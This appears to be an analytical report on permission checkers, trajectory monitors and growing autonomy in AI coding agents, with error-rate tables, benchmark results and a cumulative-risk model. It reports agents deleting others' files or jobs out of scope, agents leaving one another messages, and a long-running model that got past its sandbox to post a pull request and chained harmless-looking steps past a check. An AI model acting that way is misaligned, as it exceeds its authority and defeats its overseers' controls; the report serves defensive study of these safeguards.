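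Under this design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the checker can't determine whether the agent found it by searching the user's jobs or made it up.

Unlike rules on command names, the checker can take into account a script that the agent wrote before running it, because the record includes the agent's earlier tool calls. But the checker still has to predict what a program will do from its text, so the limits that follow from Rice's theorem apply to it too. It can also misread a long script.

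Anthropic instructs the checker to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from its incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job might have belonged to someone else, so the checker should block the deletion. By default, the checker trusts only the repository the user is working in, but users can add their own servers and storage to what it trusts. In August, Anthropic described a category of actions that the checker should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside the company.

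### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions, and measured the fast filter alone as well as both stages together.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' own work | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

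The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter has blocked. It can release them, but it can't catch anything the filter let through, so it lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate.

How many mistakes these rates produce depends on how often the agent goes out of scope. Suppose 10,000 actions reach the checker and 10 of them are out of scope. With both stages, the checker makes about

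- 0.004 × 9,990 ≈ 40 false blocks, and
- 0.17 × 10 ≈ 2 misses.

It therefore blocks about 48 actions, of which only 8 are out of scope. Five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the false-block rate is only 0.4%, because legitimate actions are much more common. The fast filter alone would block about 850 legitimate actions and probably miss at most one of the 10 out-of-scope actions. Adding the reasoning stage lets through about 800 more legitimate actions and roughly one more out-of-scope action.

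That trade is good if the extra bad action deletes a scratch file, but terrible if it deletes a production database. A false block usually does little harm, because the agent reads the reason and finds another way. Anthropic says the checker is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

The 17% figure is also uncertain. It represents about 9 misses among 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes actions that overstepped without anyone noticing, which are probably harder for a checker to detect too.

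In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a forced push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

### Tests with ambiguous requests

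*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's permission checker on requests that make the goal clear but leave some doubt about which objects the agent may touch. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 such tasks, in which an agent cancels jobs, restarts services, deletes old build files or cleans up branches.

Most of the out-of-scope actions went through. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that never reached the checker, so it could not catch any harmful edits among them. Version control makes this exemption reasonable for source code, but Ji and colleagues found that an agent will often use whichever available tool produces the needed effect, so a checker that covers only the shell misses actions taken through other tools.

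In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, published in November, Shimeng Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They recorded each action an agent submitted to its permission checker, and counted the action as out of scope if it affected any object the benchmark didn't allow for that task.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
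|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 37% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 31% |

The last two columns are the most worrying. A useful checker blocks out-of-scope actions much more often than authorized ones, but Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorized actions slightly more often, and Claude Code showed only a small difference in the right direction. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the checkers may have done no better than chance on these tasks.

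The false-block rates are also far above Anthropic's 0.4%. On a separate set of banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions, Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of authorized actions. At that rate, the checker would wrongly block about 1,200 of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, instead of 40.

Switching a checker to a stronger model does not necessarily reduce its misses. Shimeng Yang's team sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from the same company as each checker. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer every time it reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The same change raised false blocks on the banking and messaging tasks from 23 to 134 out of 224.

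More information did not reliably help either. The researchers tested nine models using the same procedure, which they based on Qwen Code's checker. On average, the models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions with the usual record, 62% when they also received tool outputs, and 59% when they received both tool outputs and each object's current owner and status. But false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied by model. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5 missed fewer actions and GPT-5.6 Luna missed more.

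### Why these results differ from the 89% catch rate

The 89% comes from the study with paid testers, where the danger was plain from the commands themselves. In AmPermBench, the command that deletes a user's own build files looks just like the one that deletes a colleague's, and only a rule about ownership distinguishes them.

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the checkers lacked the rule that the action broke, because it appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Even knowing who owned the files would not have been enough to show that the deletion was out of scope.

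The checkers were not at fault for these errors, because the benchmark's designers deliberately left the limits out of the requests and then counted every action that crossed them. A careful engineer from another team would have struggled with the same information. But real users leave out such limits too, and the colleague still loses the files. A checker can respond to a vague request by blocking the action or asking the user, which Anthropic's instructions already call for.

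The 89% therefore measures how well a checker recognises danger, while the AmPermBench results mostly measure how well it infers limits that users didn't state. A company's miss rate will depend on how its users write requests. The agents proposed an out-of-scope action in at most 3% of tasks when the request named its target directly, but in 34% to 63% when it gave only a range of tickets.

Anthropic had a model grade how harmful sessions from ordinary use were, using sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work than a benchmark is, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

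### Stating the scope in writing

Shimeng Yang's team then added to each request one sentence stating which objects the agent could change. For the old experiment files, the sentence limited deletion to those in the development environment that belonged to a user named alex and to the "auth" component, but it did not list the files. The researchers resubmitted the same recorded actions to each product's checker, with and without the added sentence.

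| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, with scope statement | False blocks, original request | False blocks, with scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the 54% in the original runs because its checker does not always give the same answer. Across three rounds with the same 24 actions and the original requests, the checker missed 13, 10 and 16. The scope statement improved results by much more than this variation, and it reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter or more lenient checker could not have done.

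The scope statements also changed what the agents tried to do. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes, as did 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's. When the agents repeated all the tasks with scope statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it often tried to write to a memory file, was refused, and left the task unfinished.

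Most of the benefit in those runs therefore came from the agents staying in scope, not from the checkers, which had no out-of-scope actions to catch. A well-intentioned agent mainly needs to be told the limits. The checker becomes important when the agent loses track of those limits or when something it reads leads it to break them.

A scope statement restores part of least privilege without limiting the tool. The agent keeps its shell, and E(T), the set of effects it can produce, does not shrink. Like a permission, the statement ties an operation, such as deleting, to particular resources. But it is enforced less reliably than an operating system's permissions, which block a forbidden operation every time. The best of these checkers still let 8% of the out-of-scope actions through.

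A scope statement can also cover work that an administrator could not plan permissions for. In the payment job, the engineer had no way of knowing which systems the agent would have to examine. But the engineer could have written this the evening before:

*Change only the payment job's code and settings. Charge only the customers the failed runs missed, once each. Do not change other teams' programs, schedules or data.*

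These limits apply to what the agent changes, not what it reads, so they don't depend on the cause of the failure. They rule out the shortcut of moving the finance team's report. They don't settle what to do if the agent finds a setting that both programs share, but it then has a clear reason to stop and ask.

### What a scope statement leaves unsolved

A checker given a scope statement may still lack the facts to apply it. A command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. In the common procedure, models with a scope statement missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, but only 4% once they also received tool outputs. Across all the tasks, scope statements alone lowered the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs lowered it to 2%, although tool outputs did not help without a scope statement.

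This gives a reason to question Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs from the checker, which it made because the outputs can contain planted instructions. As a compromise, the host could look up a few facts itself, such as a job's owner, and give the checker only those. Anthropic has begun to do something like this. Claude Code now gives the checker the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. Shimeng Yang's team added such facts only alongside the full outputs, so it is not yet clear how well they would work alone.

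Codex's checker had a different problem, because it approved some actions even after giving them a low authorization rating. It rates how well the user authorized an action separately from how risky the action is. With scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation described the action as small, limited or reversible. A company that wants firm limits has to make a low authorization rating enough to block an action, whatever the risk.

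The study's scope statements were also unrealistic. They were always correct and complete because the researchers wrote them from the benchmark's own answers. Real users will forget to state some limits, and nobody has tested how checkers handle those omissions. The study also did not measure how often a checker would have to interrupt the user to clarify the scope.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

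All the out-of-scope actions in the November study came from ordinary requests. An agent hijacked by prompt injection may be harder to catch. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test several models with 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

That result is weak evidence about the checker, though, because the newest Claude models had already learned to ignore nearly all of the attacks. Only 0.09% succeeded without the checker. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are better evidence, with 19.03% of the attacks succeeding under full access and 5.83% under automatic review. The checker probably accounts for much of that difference, though the two modes may differ in other ways.

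Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, took records of real coding sessions and inserted synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the checker against some of these attacks, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and how data should be handled. Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these figures do not estimate the miss rate in real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the checker's weaknesses.

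Researchers also study control protocols, which combine such checks on the assumption that the model itself may be untrustworthy.

### Monitoring a whole trajectory

A permission checker evaluates one action at a time, but some harm only becomes apparent over many actions, as when the agents in OpenAI's sandboxes left messages for one another in a package service. A trajectory monitor is better suited to finding such patterns because it examines the whole sequence.

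OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Until then, it had concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five parts of the current system:

1. Activation probes, which are small detectors, read the model's internal activity.
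2. A model-based reviewer takes the next look.
3. An investigative agent follows it.
4. An automated investigation comes after that.
5. People respond to the alerts.

In the August version of the system, the probes ran on every token the model produced and passed anything suspicious to investigators that used progressively more computing power. According to OpenAI, the investigators examined the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, looking for unauthorized access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. As in Claude Code's two stages, a test that needs little computing power covers everything, and one that needs more runs only where the first has found something.

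OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. They then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system that carries out the pause, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of the decision. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails.

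If both half-hours run out, about an hour passes between the first concern and the pause. That would have been much faster than the response to the package service incident, where OpenAI began stopping the runs nearly ten weeks after the first message, but too slow to help PocketOS, whose database and backups disappeared in nine seconds. To protect against harm that happens quickly, a company still needs a permission checker, a narrower credential or a delayed deletion. The monitor is useful for harm that builds up, and for finding out what else an agent did before someone stopped it.

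Some monitors act faster. The one OpenAI built in July for a long-running model can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this level uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies a lot by type of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the cost concerns internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors. Claude Code's checker uses much less computing power, since it adds only a small number of tokens to each tool call. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for these tokens in August.

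Monitors also depend on how much of an agent's behavior they can interpret. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Claude Code's checker never receives the agent's reasoning, so it depends less on that source of evidence. It can block a harmful command from a model that hides its intentions, if the command itself is recognizably harmful. But if only the reasoning reveals a harmful plan, the checker can't catch it, though a monitor that reads the reasoning might.

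## How longer and more independent work changes the tradeoff

A checker that protects well enough during a short task may not do so during a long one, because every action is another chance for a mistake to get through. Agents also save people the most work on long tasks, so owners have a strong reason to let them run.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that a share a of an agent's actions is out of scope, that the permission checker misses a share m of those, and that nobody can undo a share u of the ones it misses. Each action then has a probability of amu of doing lasting harm. If the actions are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances for the next, the probability of at least one lasting harm in n actions is

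1 − (1 − amu)ⁿ.

We can set m to 0.17, the miss rate of Claude Code's checker on real overeager actions in March. The other two values, a = 0.001 and u = 0.1, are only illustrative. The product is 0.000017, or about one lasting harm in 59,000 actions.

| Actions | Chance of at least one lasting harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 82% |

The agent and the checker are the same in every row. As long as the risk is small, it grows in proportion to n, so a task ten times as long is equally safe only if amu is ten times smaller. An owner who will accept a 1% chance of lasting harm could let this agent take about 590 actions.

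The results depend heavily on the inputs. If u were 0.008, matching Anthropic's estimate for all actions, the risk over 10,000 actions would be 1.4%. If m were 0.54, as it was for Claude Code on the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, the risk would be 42%. Companies may not know their own miss rates. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in open-ended real work. The model is therefore better for comparing short tasks with long ones than for predicting how often harm will occur.

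Under the formula, combined risk depends on the total number of actions, so a hundred sessions of 100 actions carry the same risk as one session of 10,000. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes to over 100. A typical session had about four prompts. At 40 actions per session, a company would reach 10,000 actions in 250 sessions.

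A long session can still be more dangerous than many short ones. Between short sessions, a person can notice a mistake, restate the limits and restart the agent with a clean context, but none of this happens while an agent runs overnight.

### Why the actions are not independent

One misunderstanding can cause many out-of-scope actions. If an agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy, every change it makes there is out of scope. The checker can repeat its errors too. If it misreads a sentence as permission for one deletion, it will probably approve the next one for the same reason. Earlier actions can also make later ones more harmful, as when an agent deletes a backup and then the original.

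This clustering changes the chance that a long task causes lasting harm. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry twice the average risk per action. For a task of 100 actions, the chance of lasting harm is still about 0.2%. For a task of 100,000 actions, the chance falls from 82% to 48%, but each risky task causes more than three lasting harms on average.

Researchers have debated a similar question about agents that fail to finish their tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research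 group METR, found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If the same were true of lasting harm, the table would overstate the danger of long tasks. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this kind of data can't establish such a decline, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Averaging over them can make risk seem to decline when it is constant or even rising within each task. The same thing happens in the half-and-half example, where harm levels off once most of the risky tasks have gone wrong.

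Tasks seem to differ a great deal in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis of METR runs in which an agent tried the same task several times. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

To test whether length matters, Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and scored only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the full problem had twice as many steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that the failure rate rises during long tasks, and recommends planning for worse results than a constant rate would predict.

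These experiments measured wrong answers, not out-of-scope actions, and a wrong answer often harms nobody. OpenAI's experience is more relevant. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which would raise *a* as a task goes on.

### How autonomy has grown

The best public data on how long agents work alone come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its customers.

| Measure | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
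|---|---|---|
| Longest stretches of work (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions | Over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions | About 9% for experienced users |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on complex tasks |

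A turn is the period from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so the growth came from a small number of ambitious uses. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic thinks may be because many new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

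Experienced users used automatic approval more and also interrupted more. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that users are paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

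People were also less involved in complex tasks, which tend to have more steps. The agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The 87% and 67% figures are probably both too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

The kind of work has changed too. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software more often affects things outside a project folder, so the shift probably raises u. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Many dangerous mistakes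 concern how the agent does the work, as when it responds to a reasonable request to clean up branches by deleting from a shared server.

By August, Claude Code was working nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's product blog. Much of that increase presumably came from removing approval prompts, since the old default stopped the agent to ask about each command. The increase doesn't mean that tasks became nine times longer, but people do have fewer occasions to notice that something is wrong.

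Some tasks have become very long, though. One of Nuro's overnight research agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If it took one action every ten seconds, it would have taken about 2,500 actions, with a 4% chance of lasting harm under the illustrative values. Human review of its code changes should lower u.

Vorwerck also describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses automatic checking for most work but verifies each call by hand when an agent touches production infrastructure. The engineer weighs the time saved against the likely mistake and "how catastrophic that would be". In the model's terms, he accepts a larger n where u is small and spends time on manual checks to lower m where u is large.

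### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI then let some of its staff use it under monitoring.

In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that significantly improved on earlier results. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model kept trying for about an hour and got past the restrictions. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

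OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cited it. The disclosure did little harm and may even have helped the other contestants, but an equally persistent agent could have published a customer's data.

The error began with two conflicting instructions, and the model should have known which had priority. A short-lived agent might have made the same choice, met the restriction and stopped. The longer run gave the model many more attempts, which let it get past the restriction and complete the mistaken action. An agent can also learn about a restriction from each failed attempt, so its chance of success may rise with every try.

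In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been assigned. After an automated check blocked its first attempt, it found a series of steps that passed. Each step looked acceptable alone, but together they produced an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that safety checks must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

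OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It then trained the model to remember its instructions better, added a monitor that checks whole trajectories, and restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

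That result is encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI published no counts. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process that the model was allowed to kill on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out before running. The replay also tested the safeguards on the situations that had inspired them, where they should do best.

### How much autonomy to grant

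One response to longer tasks is to apply least privilege throughout the work and require new authorization for anything beyond what the current task needs. Official guidance in Singapore and China recommends limiting agents to the privileges their tasks require. In the strictest version, software checks the agent's authority before every action, and people decide whether to allow the most serious ones. An agent can earn more freedom through a record of reliable work.

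The cumulative risk model strongly supports this approach. If the agent has no authority to cause an effect, that effect adds nothing to the risk, whether the agent takes 100 actions or 100,000. But a checker that misses a fixed share of dangerous actions will eventually let one through if the agent keeps proposing them.

This argument is weaker for general-purpose tools. If an agent needs to run code it has written, authorizing that permission 500 times gives it the same authority each time. Asking a person to approve each step may even make the check worse, because of approval fatigue. New authorization is more useful when the agent requests something it didn't have before, such as another credential or access to another team's system.

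Review also has to happen before harm becomes permanent. Suppose the 10,000-action task runs in 100 stages, and a staging copy holds back each stage's outside effects until a person has reviewed them. If the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful effects, the risk of lasting harm falls from 16% to about 7%. If the effects take place immediately, the same reviews may find the damage, but too late to prevent it.

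Anthropic and OpenAI would generally invest in monitoring and the ability to intervene rather than take powerful tools away from agents. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks the important thing is that people can notice a problem and step in. A study of its own staff offers some support for this approach. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the study did not compare how much harm occurred with more and with fewer interventions.

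OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a long-running model will do, so some problems will appear only in use. A limited release under close monitoring can reveal them while the damage is still small. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment when customers get access.

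To do this, OpenAI has paused training and used computing power for monitoring. It has also moved toward requiring more evidence in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models hard to analyze so rigorously.

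Both companies sell agents and benefit when customers give those agents more work. Monitoring also comes too late to stop harm that happens in seconds, and it works only where someone has installed it, as OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks learning from incidents can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. If they only patch one symptom after another, he warns, they are "sitting on a time bomb". Training a model to remember instructions addresses a cause of some failures, but it may not stop a model that remembers a restriction and tries to get past it anyway.

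In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building agents with the highest level of autonomy. They rank systems by how much the model controls, from those where its output has no effect on what the program does next to those where it can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They call the latter fully autonomous and argue that this freedom could let an agent override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

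Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that several risks increase together as people hand over control. A chatbot's wrong answer can mislead its reader, but the same error in an agent can determine its next ten actions. People may also trust the system too much and stop looking for mistakes, and a hijacked agent can use stolen information to cause further harm. They recognize that autonomy has benefits, such as helping people with disabilities, but think the safety risks outweigh them at the highest level of autonomy.

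They reached this position by reviewing products and earlier research, not by measuring how often agents cause harm. That is a reasonable basis for caution about severe events too rare to measure, but it doesn't show where the line should be. The definition also leaves room for disagreement. Every coding agent with a shell can write and run code, but one in a well-built sandbox does so within constraints that people set in advance. OpenAI's long-running model also ran in a sandbox, but it got out.

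In the payment job, all three positions would probably allow an agent to reproduce the failure on a copy of the database. They differ over releasing the repair into production. Continuous least privilege would require new authorization for the release, and Mitchell and colleagues' position would require people to keep control over what the code could do. Supporters of monitoring might let the agent release the repair on its own if they could watch the effects and reverse them in time. They could reverse the code change but not a payment.

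### Whether better alignment can keep up

Longer tasks need not become more dangerous if agents go out of scope less often. In the simple model, the risk stays the same when n doubles and a halves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time had been doubling about every 207 days. If the number of actions grew at that rate, it would rise 3.4 times in a year, so a would have to fall from 0.001 to about 0.0003 to keep the risk per task constant. The number of actions may not grow exactly in step with task length, since a better model can sometimes do the same work in fewer actions.

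Tasks can also get longer without a new model. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew smoothly between model releases, which suggests that users were coming to trust the models they already had with more work. If safer behavior leads people to supervise less and assign harder work, a larger *n* will offset some of the improvement in *a*.

There is good evidence that some causes of out-of-scope actions are becoming rarer. The newest Claude models ignored nearly all the planted instructions in Trajectory Labs' tests, even without a checker. Agents given clear scope statements proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. OpenAI reports that its long-running model stayed aligned for longer after being trained to remember instructions, but doesn't say how much longer.

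Greater ability can also have the opposite effect. METR noticed in 2025 that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. An agent needs that skill to debug a program, but it can also use it when a permission check refuses a request, as OpenAI's model did. Capability and alignment therefore both affect a, and an agent that makes fewer careless mistakes may succeed more often at the out-of-scope actions it does attempt.

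No published series measures a on comparable work over several generations of models, so it is unclear whether a is falling fast enough. Short tests can't answer the question by themselves. Even with no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8% of runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent does lasting harm less than once in 100,000 actions, a tester would need about 300,000 representative actions with no lasting harm, and more if they came from a few long sessions, because actions within a session tend to go right or wrong together.
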